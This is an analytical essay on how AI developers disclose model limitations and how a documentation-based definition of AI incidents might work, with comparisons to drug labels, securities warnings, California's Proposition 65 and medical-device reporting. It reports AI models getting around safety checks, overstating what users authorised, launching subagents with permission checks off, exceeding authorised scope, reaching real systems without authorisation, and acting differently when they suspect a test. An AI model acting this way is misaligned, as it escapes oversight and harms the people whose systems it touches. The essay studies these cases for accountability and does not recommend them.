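Suppose five developers sell assistants that delete files in one, two, three, four and five sessions per thousand, respectively. Buyers know the five rates but not which developer has which. If nobody discloses, buyers assume the average rate, three, for everyone. The developers at one and two can look better to buyers by proving their rates. Once they have, the average among the silent developers is four, so the developer at three discloses too. That raises the average to 4.5, so the developer at four also discloses. Buyers then know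 that the remaining developer's rate is five, though it has disclosed nothing. Economists call this process unraveling.

Vague wording doesn't help anyone in this theory. "Between one and five per thousand" is true of all five assistants, but a suspicious buyer who reads it will assume five, since a developer with a better figure would have given it. In the model above, any developer with a better rate than the worst would lose more sales by keeping quiet than by disclosing, and *s* would be negative.

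AI models only partly meet the theory's conditions. One condition is that buyers know the developer has the information. But a developer that never measured deletions has nothing to disclose, and buyers can't tell it apart from one that is hiding a bad result. General-purpose models can fail in so many ways that no developer measures them all, so silence about any one failure is weak evidence that the developer is hiding something.

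Buyers also have to notice what a developer hasn't disclosed. A bank comparing five coding assistants may ask each vendor for a deletion rate, but a chatbot user who has never opened the developer's disclosure document is unlikely to wonder what it omits.

Outsiders can test a developer's stated rate, as they did at DEF CON, but verifying it is difficult because the result depends on which sessions are sampled. A developer might find deletions in 0.4 percent of short, tidy tasks while a customer finds them in 0.9 percent of long, messy ones, and both would have measured correctly. The developer may also have updated the model between the two measurements.

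In the theory of Grossman and Milgrom, readers assume the worst when a disclosure is vague. But under the documentation-based definition, someone deciding whether an event counts as an incident treats any event that fits the wording as disclosed. A vague sentence can therefore look bad to a careful buyer and still protect the developer from a finding that an incident occurred. Which effect is larger depends on how many buyers are careful and how strict the adjudicators are. Drug makers, listed companies and sellers of consumer goods have faced similar choices for decades.

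### Seventy reactions on a drug label

In 2011, Jon Duke, a physician at the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana, and his colleagues measured the length of American drug warnings. According to Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*, they downloaded every label on a federal website on one day in December 2009. Their language-processing software, which was 94 percent accurate in an earlier test, extracted 534,125 adverse reactions from 5,602 labels.

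The median label listed 49 different reactions, and the average was about 70. More than a tenth of the labels listed over 150, and the highest count was 525. Labels for newer drugs listed significantly more reactions than those for older drugs, and labels for the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs listed more than the rest.

In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidelines against "exhaustive lists of every reported adverse event, no matter how infrequent or minor". Duke and colleagues concluded that the guidelines did not appear to have reduced overwarning. That is a reasonable conclusion, but we can't tell from a single day's labels how long they would have been without the guidelines.

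Later counts suggest that Duke's software was not the reason labels appeared so long. *Ontology-based literature mining and class effect analysis of adverse drug reactions* (2018) used 99 annotated labels with 5,158 reaction terms, or about 52 each. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* (2022) used a database that links 1,430 drugs to 139,756 reactions, about 98 per drug, though the database also draws on public documents other than package inserts.

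Fear of lawsuits is one explanation for the long lists on drug labels. In a National Academies chapter on drug interactions, Dr. Staffa described companies that list even theoretical interactions because they worry that "they will somehow be held liable for missing something down the road". Companies draft the labels, but the FDA has the final say over the content, so a regulator's approval has not kept the lists short.

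The other explanation is that doctors keep discovering real harms. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025) followed 37 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 1997 and 2013. On the average label, "warnings and precautions", the section for serious risks, grew from 5.1 entries to 8.5 over ten years. All but two of the drugs gained at least one entry, and these are warnings that a label should include. Popular drugs may also have longer lists partly because more patients take them, which brings more reactions to light.

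The drug evidence therefore shows that warning lists can grow very long, but not how much of the growth is defensive or what readers miss. In a commentary on Duke's study, the pharmacists Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo called for testing labels against outcomes, including whether health care providers understand them. Long labels can still be specific. Most of these entries name a definite reaction, and labels often give its frequency in trials, so a doctor who looks up a symptom can find something useful even on a label with 300 entries.

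### Corporate warnings in court

American companies have a more direct incentive to word their warnings defensively. Under a 1995 law, shareholders generally can't sue over a wrong forecast if the company accompanied it with "meaningful" cautionary language. This rule closely resembles a documentation-based test, because the company writes the warning and a judge later decides whether it excuses what happened.

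As written, the rules don't reward padding. Congress wanted companies to list only important and specific risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells them to be concise. According to *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a note by the law firm Katten, it is "well settled" that warnings that could apply to any company give too little protection.

Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu checked whether judges actually rule this way. For *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a working paper that they published in a journal in 2021, they collected 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on a company's warnings. The suits covered 231 annual reports. For each report they measured three things:

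- length, as the number of words in the section on risks
- specificity, as the share of words that name a person, organization, place, date or amount
- standardization, as the share of words in sentences built from phrases common in the company's industry

They compared length and specificity with those of the company's most similar competitor, and controlled for the company's size, riskiness, industry and location.

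Companies with longer and less specific warnings did better in court. Judges were 7.6 percent less likely to find warnings inadequate when they were in the longest quarter of the sample rather than the shortest, and 13.7 percent less likely when they were in the least specific quarter rather than the most specific. Judges were less likely to dismiss a suit after finding the warnings inadequate.

The judges' opinions help explain the pattern. Cazier and colleagues read more than 500 of them and found that judges most often considered warnings inadequate because the company had left out an important risk. A longer list is less likely to omit such a risk, and a broad phrase covers more outcomes. Some judges also took length as a sign of substance. One dismissed a suit against Motorola after noting that the company's risk factors were "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages".

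By contrast, the length of a company's warnings made no difference across 33,725 company-years to whether SEC reviewers sent a letter criticizing them. Companies that used their industry's stock phrases were less likely to receive a letter, but only by about 0.5 percent. The reviewers complained most often about a lack of specificity, though in a sample of 200 letters they asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one seven times. A company that reads such letters will learn that it is safer to list too many risks than too few.

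This is good evidence that defensive wording is correlated with legal success, but not that it causes it. Cazier and colleagues acknowledge that the longer and vaguer warnings may have been better in ways they did not measure. Every company in the court sample had also already been sued, so the results can't show whether specific warnings prevent suits. The finding about specificity came mainly from missing names of people, places and organizations, and much less from missing numbers. It therefore supports the general idea that broad wording protects its author, but is weaker evidence on whether a developer gains by leaving out a figure such as 0.4 percent.

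Investors penalize companies for long, generic risk warnings. Earlier research reviewed by Cazier and colleagues linked longer risk sections to a higher cost of capital, and more specific ones to stronger market reactions and better risk assessments by analysts. Companies kept writing long, generic warnings even though they faced the pressure that Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts, in a market with many professional readers.

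The SEC tried to change this with its 2020 rules, which responded to "increasingly lengthy and generic" warnings, in the words of the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024). According to the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?*, companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors must now add a summary of up to two pages. The problem has persisted, and Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* reports that the agency's current chair wants to reduce the bloat, which he connects with companies' fear of lawsuits.

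Atkins suggests moving hazards common to all companies into a shared public list, so that each company can focus its report on its own hazards. AI developers could do the same with limitations that every language model has. A model card would then have room to describe how the model is worse than its competitors.

### California's cancer warnings

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state has listed as causing cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list has about 900 entries. A business can be sued for omitting a required warning but faces little legal risk for giving an unnecessary one, so warnings have spread. The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025) quotes a 2016 Harvard paper's criticism that the law "fails miserably at distinguishing between large and small risks".

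In 2016, California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which administers the law, began to require most product warnings to name at least one chemical. Businesses objected that these warnings would not fit on small packages, so OEHHA also allowed a vaguer short form that could consist of little more than "WARNING: Cancer" and a web address.

Businesses then put the short form on washing machines, refrigerators and other products with plenty of room. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) for a new rule, OEHHA concluded that leaving the chemical's name off the short form had "caused its over-use". A business that had to name a chemical would first have to find out whether its product exposed anyone to one. With the short form, it could skip that step and still protect itself from lawsuits. One customer asked a pet bed company about its warning and learned from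 the office manager that nothing in the bed could cause cancer, but the company believed it had to put the warning on everything.

Between 2019 and 2023, OEHHA wrote to 40 businesses, 33 of which used the short form, to ask which exposures their warnings were for. Most of the 40 did not identify an exposure that was likely to need a warning. The sample was not random, some businesses never replied, and OEHHA was making the case for its own proposal. Still, the evidence is unusually direct because OEHHA asked the businesses that issued the warnings.

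### Removing the problem instead of disclosing it

California's Proposition 65 may have affected manufacturers more than shoppers, who, critics usually say, see so many warnings that they stop paying attention. Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues at Silent Spring Institute, a research group that studies chemicals and health, and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. According to the institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025), 78 percent said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 63 percent said it had also changed products they sold outside California. Ohayon found that companies mainly wanted to avoid putting a cancer warning on a product.

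These accounts come from the companies themselves, the group is small, and executives may like to describe their employers as responsible. OEHHA (2025) credits the law with reducing lead in toothpaste and hair dye and removing toluene, a solvent listed for reproductive harm, from nail products.

Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for the law's effect by tracking 37 chemicals in blood and urine samples from a national health survey between 1999 and 2016. Levels generally fell across the country, whether or not California had listed the chemical. Comparing Californians with other Americans can't easily isolate the law's effect either, because manufacturers tend to reformulate for the whole country at once. The results are consistent with the interviews, but federal rules and consumer campaigns could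 account for part of the decline.

Some manufacturers also appear to have replaced listed chemicals with similar unlisted ones. After California listed bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, its median level fell by 15 percent, while the level of its unlisted relative bisphenol S rose by 20 percent. Similarly, when California listed the plastic additive DEHP in 2003, DEHP levels fell and levels of a related additive, DiNP, rose. Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024) reports that DiNP levels fell after California listed it too. The institute received part of its funding for this work from settlements in Proposition 65 lawsuits, so it has some stake in the law's reputation.

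The reformulations suggest that a developer could also fix the problem, an option that the model of the coding assistant left out. Suppose a fix costs $200,000 a year. The developer would choose it over losing $300,000 in sales by publishing the 0.4 percent figure, or bearing the $2 million cost of silence. But if the developer is allowed to write "may take unintended actions" instead, and this loses only $20,000 in sales, the fix costs more than the vague disclosure. The developer then has no financial reason to fix the assistant, and it goes on deleting files.

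Disclosure rules can improve a product even if hardly anyone reads the disclosures, provided that the developer would be embarrassed to publish them. "WARNING: Cancer" is embarrassing even without the name of a chemical, but "May take unintended actions" is not. That embarrassment may be why companies removed ingredients even when they could have used the short form. Just as manufacturers replaced bisphenol A with the similar bisphenol S, a developer could train its assistant to stop deleting files without noticing that it had started overwriting them.

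### Why vagueness is the better-supported worry

In Cazier and colleagues' court sample, the link with favorable rulings was nearly twice as large for unspecific language as for length. The link with unspecific language remained when they controlled for the topics each company's warnings covered, while the link with length weakened. One possible reason is that long documents help partly by covering more risks, which may be useful to readers.

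In California, vagueness led to excess: warnings did not have to be specific, so businesses could warn about everything. The drug labels are the best example of long disclosure, but new knowledge explains part of their length, and a searchable list of definite reactions is still of some use.

For AI, the evidence gives more reason to expect limitations that are too vague than lists that are too long. Vague entries could still multiply, because they take little effort to write. But this evidence is by analogy, and AI developers have a reason to be specific that a maker of pet beds does not, because they compete on measured performance and a business customer may demand figures. A vague entry can also be honest. A developer that has seen three unexplained deletions may not know the rate, although it could still report seeing three in 700 test sessions.

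The choice of remedy depends on which problem is worse. A limit on the number of entries would push developers to merge specific warnings into broad ones. California instead made each warning longer. Under the rule explained in OEHHA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024), the short form must name at least one chemical, and grows from 2–5 words to 8–14. OEHHA expects that businesses with no chemical to name will drop the warning. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, businesses may keep using the old wording until January 2028.

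## What model and system cards say about limitations

AI developers' current documents are less vague about their models' limitations than corporate and consumer warnings would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI describe many failures in detail, but often without a figure that an outsider could check. Omission is the more serious problem. Developers have released models before publishing a card, referred readers to another model's card for the limitations, and withheld evidence that readers would need to judge their claims.

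### Where to find the limitations

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and has no section titled "Limitations". Anthropic describes weaknesses throughout the document. It mentions on page 11 that the quality of the model's output varies by language, starts discussing the model's shortcomings as a researcher on page 35, and brings up invented facts on page 122. A four-page summary at the front collects many of the main findings, but not the remark about languages.

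Most of this long document describes tests and their results, including about 40 pages on what the model can do and 27 on its welfare. Those pages make the limitations harder to find, but this differs from over-disclosure because they add little to the set of failures that Anthropic could later call disclosed.

Google's cards are much shorter. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews", and its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists known limitations among the essential information a card should provide. However, a card can have a limitations section that doesn't describe any limitations itself. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. Its "Known Limitations" section only refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google had last updated ten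 weeks earlier.

According to its card, the robotics model specializes in spatial understanding and in detecting whether a robot has succeeded at a task. A robot maker would want to know how often the model misjudges a distance, or reports that a gripper is holding a part when it isn't. The older card it refers to was written for a general-purpose model and probably doesn't give those error rates. If that card warns of mistakes in general terms, anyone applying a documentation-based definition of an AI incident has to decide whether the warning covers a dropped part on a factory floor.

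Cards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a different problem. On the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describes the model and gives commands for running it on one's own computers. Whoever runs the model chooses the instructions, filters and tools. Google can measure how the model fails on its own, but it can't give a failure rate for products that other people haven't built yet.

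### Three tests for a limitation statement

A statement used as a standard for judging incidents should name a specific behavior, give a rate and the test conditions, and be something that people outside the company could disprove. The table applies these three criteria to statements about recent models. The statements about Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's card. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the one about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that model's November card. Those about GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's announcement page for the model.

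| Model | Statement | Specific behavior? | Rate and conditions? | Could an outsider disprove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Output quality "varies by language" | No | No | Hardly, as it gives no language or size of difference |
| Mythos 5.1 | It responds badly to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models | Partly | No rate in the summary | Only by finding that it does no worse than they do |
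| Mythos 5.1 | It worked around safety checks, or turned them off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Yes | Yes | No, as only Anthropic has the logs |
| Mythos 5.2 | It overestimates how novel minor variations on existing work are | Yes | Conditions, but no rate | Partly, as experts could check examples |
| GPT-6 Astra | The absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings | No | No | No |
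| GPT-6 Astra | It went beyond the authorized target in 0% of cases on one test, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access to the same test |

The last statement is a performance claim, and the rest are limitations. It is also the only one that does well on all three tests, probably because a developer has more reason to be exact about good results.

The card supports its admission of "somewhat more often" with a section of results, but the phrase is a very weak standard for judging incidents. If a tester found that Mythos 5.1 responded badly twice or even ten times as often as its predecessors, "somewhat" might be disputed, but "more often" would still be true. The only clear way to refute the statement is to show that the model does no worse than earlier ones, and that finding would not be reported as an incident.

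Comparisons that favor the new model are easier to refute. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This phrase contains no rate either, but a test in which Astra did worse than Sol in such scenarios would contradict it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards "strong", which no test result could contradict.

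Comparisons with the previous model can also hide a long decline. Suppose each new model fails 30 percent more often than the last, and each time the developer discloses that it fails "somewhat more often". After five releases, the failure rate is 3.7 times the original, even though every card was accurate. This example is hypothetical, and Anthropic's cards also report improvements. For example, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task.

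### What 0.01 percent and zero leave open

The figure of 0.01 percent comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases it started subagents (AI agents that do part of a job) with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

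This disclosure is specific and useful, but it gives a rate per completion, which is easy to misread. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds in one long task. If a task took 200 completions and failures were independent, a failure rate of 0.01 percent per completion would affect almost 2 percent of tasks. Failures probably cluster in certain tasks, so the true share would be lower, but a customer deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight still needs the rate per task.

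An outsider can't refute the figure either, because a higher rate in a customer's own logs could come from a difference in the tasks sampled, as with the coding assistant's deletions.

How much OpenAI's zero shows also depends on how many times it ran the test. If a model never fails in *n* independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A hundred attempts without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to about 3 percent, and 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1 percent. Either would be a large improvement on 48 percent, but a customer running a million tasks would have to plan for far more failures at 3 percent than at 0.1 percent.

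### Honest statements that excuse everything

OpenAI added its remark about reliability on September 9, 2026, six days after first publishing the card. It advised readers to interpret the lack of observed failures alongside the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring, and signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. This advice is scientifically sound, and the card would have been worse without it. But an adjudicator who treated the remark as a disclosed limitation could use it to excuse any failure in any setting.

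The remark describes a limitation of OpenAI's evidence rather than of the model, unlike "the model invents legal citations." Cards contain many statements of both kinds, often close together. A documentation-based definition works much better if only limitations of the model can keep an event from counting as an incident. Otherwise, developers that are candid about how little their tests prove would face fewer incident findings than developers that overstate what their tests show.

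Some disclosed limitations are reassuring. The statement about Mythos 5.2 comes from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific problems, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic used the results to help judge whether the model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If users found that the model could produce feasible plans, it would be more dangerous than the card suggests.

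Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the threshold, but he wants to know what score would have changed the company's mind. Exact results do little to help outsiders hold a developer accountable unless the developer also publishes the score that would count as a failure.

A limitation can be specific and still be nearly impossible to detect. In the first version of its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had made Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, for example by designing chips or training systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage in a blog post titled *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. An engineer who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could not know whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had deliberately weakened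 it.

In the card's changelog, dated two days after publication, Anthropic calls that passage a description of the "initial version" of these safeguards. This revision was more consequential than its correction of mislabeled figures the same day.

### Can a rate from an artificial test serve as a baseline?

Suppose a developer reports that its model breaks a rule in 3 percent of test scenarios, and a customer then sees the model break it in 6 percent of real sessions. The model has departed from its documentation only if the test was meant to predict the rate in sessions like the customer's. Developers usually design safety tests to provoke failures instead, because ordinary tasks would produce too few to study.

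OpenAI's test, for example, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the scope it was given. OpenAI built the test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, and ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the public product's safeguards. Sol's 48 percent rate of exceeding its scope is therefore not an estimate for everyday use. The figure is useful for comparison because OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the same test, so the drop to zero reflects some difference between the models.

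A model's behavior is even harder to predict when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. Mythos 5.2 also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

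A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *x* its failure rate in those runs, and *y* its failure rate in the others. The measured rate *t* is

*t* = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*

Suppose a model suspects a test in 95 percent of runs, and the measured failure rate across all runs is 3 percent. If suspicion makes no difference, the model also fails in 3 percent of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test. But if it never fails when it suspects a test, all the failures come from the other 5 percent of runs, and it fails in 60 percent of those. A developer can't tell from the measured rate alone which figure is closer to the truth. If the model seldom suspects a test in real use, its failure rate when it doesn't suspect one is the better guide to how often it will fail there.

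Sixty percent is the worst case. A model can mention that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would have. Developers can compare the runs in which it voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't, but this comparison is less reliable when there are fewer runs without voiced suspicion, and it misses any suspicion the model doesn't voice.

Models don't necessarily behave better when they believe they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Their actions might have been acceptable in a simulation, but affected real systems.

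An incident rate also depends heavily on which transcripts the developer includes in the total. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of these incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. A developer could truthfully publish either rate, but the second makes the same behavior look about 2,500 times rarer.

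The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. However willing the company was to disclose incidents, it could not have included this one in anything it published before then.

Rates from artificial tests are therefore best used to compare models on the same test. If a developer reports 0 percent and an outsider repeats the test and gets 10 percent, something is wrong with the model or the report. For readers to judge real use, a developer would have to publish rates from it, as Anthropic did with its 0.01 percent, and state how much of the behavior its monitoring is likely to miss. If a monitor catches half the cases, the true rate is twice the published one.

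### Missing cards and blank sections

Large companies write unusually full model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, most of them from much smaller developers. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the limitations, evaluation and environmental impact sections blank. The study is two years old, but it covers far more developers than any close reading of frontier cards can.

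In another experiment, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association between the new cards and more downloads. Downloads aren't sales, and a full card contains much besides limitations, but the result suggests that the users a developer gains with better documentation may partly offset the sales it loses by admitting weaknesses.

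Broader measures of openness have not improved steadily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores major developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models and how they build them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to new questions and companies in the index. The 2025 AI Agent Index surveyed 30 products and found that most developers shared little about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

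Researchers have also begun to review the cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers planned to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards were, without testing the models.

Some models have been released without a card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card. A spokesperson had said on April 2 that one was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published it a week later. Google's index now includes a card for the model, last updated in June 2025.

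A similar question came up in late November 2026, when the index listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon but had no separate entry for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google may have covered Neon in another document. But under a documentation-based definition, any delay between a model's release and its card matters, because people are using the model with no card to compare its behavior with.

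### What reviewers saw in private

The best evidence of what public documents omit comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Alongside its system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue in more detail about whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The public, redacted version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. METR reviewed parts of the report with access to material that the public didn't have.

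The report's chapter on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, does have a section called "Limitations". It takes up about two pages and has four entries:

- models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes
- relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow
- models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes
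- some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects

All four are reasonable cautions about what Anthropic may have failed to notice, but the headings don't show how likely each one is, and no single event would prove any of them false.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

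The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version has a passage on the monitoring's limitations, but its readers could not have reached the same conclusion without those examples.

METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers saw the internal report but not the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

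In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model's ability to accelerate Anthropic's research as "in line with current trends" and reported that outside testing by METR was consistent with its own assessment of low risk. METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI.

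The card concerns one model, while METR's estimate covers the company's progress as a whole a month later, so the two documents don't flatly contradict each other. But someone who had read only the card would have had little reason to expect METR's figure. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

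METR had also found fault with an earlier report, from February 2026. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Most of the November evidence remains private. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a company worried about dangerous AI shouldn't help others build it sooner. METR negotiated the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they usually don't when a developer leaves something out of a card.

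Under a documentation-based definition, a failure described only in a private report is not a disclosed limitation. If the failure then happens to a customer, it counts as an incident even though the developer knew about it. But the customer has to notice and report it, which is less likely if they don't know what to look for.

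## How medical product law treats harms already on the label

Makers of drugs and medical devices also list their products' known harms in the labeling, which consists of the label, the instructions and the other written information that accompanies the product. A harm or error that the labeling already describes is called an expected event, and regulators have had to decide whether companies must report such events.

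The answer depends on the product and the country:

| Product | Does labeling a harm remove the duty to report it? |
|---|---|
| US medical devices | Not if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, but labeling can keep a failure from counting as a malfunction |
| US drugs | Usually not, but the company can report the harm months later if the label describes it specifically enough |
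| EU medical devices | Yes for side-effects, if the maker documents them, quantifies them and reports significant increases, but not for malfunctions |
| EU diagnostic tests | Yes for wrong results, on similar conditions |

Under none of these rules can a company escape reporting a serious harm just by warning that something might go wrong.

### American devices

An American device maker must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have contributed to. It must also report a malfunction if a similar one would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

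Federal regulations (21 CFR 803.3) define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Performance specifications include every claim in the labeling. If the label of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, states that the battery lasts eight hours and it dies after three, the pump has malfunctioned, even if a nurse had a spare ready. The maker could reduce the number of malfunctions by claiming a shorter battery life, as the malware detector's developer could by claiming less. But a pump that stops without warning would still count as a malfunction, because it fails to perform as intended.

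According to the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, a device maker must report a complication listed in the labeling if the device caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A device "contributed" if it may have been a factor. Events that the maker anticipated "are not exempt from reporting". For example, if a heart valve's labeling warns of blood clots and a clot from the valve gives a patient a stroke, the maker still has to report the stroke.

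Labeling has more effect on whether malfunctions must be reported. The FDA's next example is a device whose labeling warns that another company's component is incompatible and would make the device inoperable. If someone combines them anyway and the device stops working, the maker doesn't have to report a malfunction, because the labeling warned against the combination, though the FDA encourages a voluntary report. If the combination may have led to a death or serious injury, however, the maker has to report it.

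The warning therefore removes near misses from the mandatory record. Normally, when a health worker catches a malfunction before it harms the patient, the maker must still report it if a repeat would be likely to do serious harm. If the malfunction happened because the worker used the incompatible component, no one would have to report it, even though a series of such near misses would be good evidence that hospitals weren't reading the warning.

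Under an AI law that followed this pattern, the developer's documents would determine which harmless failures count, but would be irrelevant once a failure had caused serious harm. Disclosing a limitation could then reduce the number of recorded flaws, but not the number of serious incidents.

The FDA also makes it harder to use the labeling as a pretext for not reporting. A device maker must keep a file on each event that might be reportable, including events it decides not to report. The file has to record how the company reached its decision and should name the person who made it. FDA inspectors can read and copy these files. Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the event, so makers have less to lose by reporting and less reason to write labeling that avoids reports. The main exceptions are exemptions the FDA grants, including one that let makers report some known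 problems in summary form.

### American drugs and the specificity rule

Under the US federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, drug companies have 15 days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's current labeling does not list it.

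A company cannot make every related harm expected by wording its label broadly, because an event is still unexpected under the rule if it is more severe or more specific than the related event on the label. In the regulation's example of severity, the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, a sign in a blood test that the liver may be under strain, or hepatitis, which is inflammation of the liver. Hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue, is then unexpected, and the company has 15 days to report a serious case.

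An event is also unexpected under the rule if it is more specific than the one on the label. For example, if a label lists "cerebral vascular accidents", an older term for strokes, a cerebral thromboembolism is unexpected because it is a particular kind of stroke, in which a clot blocks a blood vessel in the brain.

A company also can't argue that any pharmacologist would have predicted the harm from the drug's chemistry, because only the label counts.

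This rule would make vague wording a disadvantage for an AI developer. If the coding assistant's developer had warned that it "may take unintended actions", a test based only on documentation could excuse all 90 file deletions. Under the drug rule, all 90 would be unexpected, because deleting a file is far more specific than taking an unintended action. In terms of *B* and *L*, the rule removes from *L* any behavior that is more severe or more specific than the entry it fits, so broad entries cover very little.

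The rule does not discourage long lists of harms, and it may be one more reason drug labels are long. A company that wants both necrosis and hepatitis to count as expected has to list both, although it gains only a later reporting deadline by doing so.

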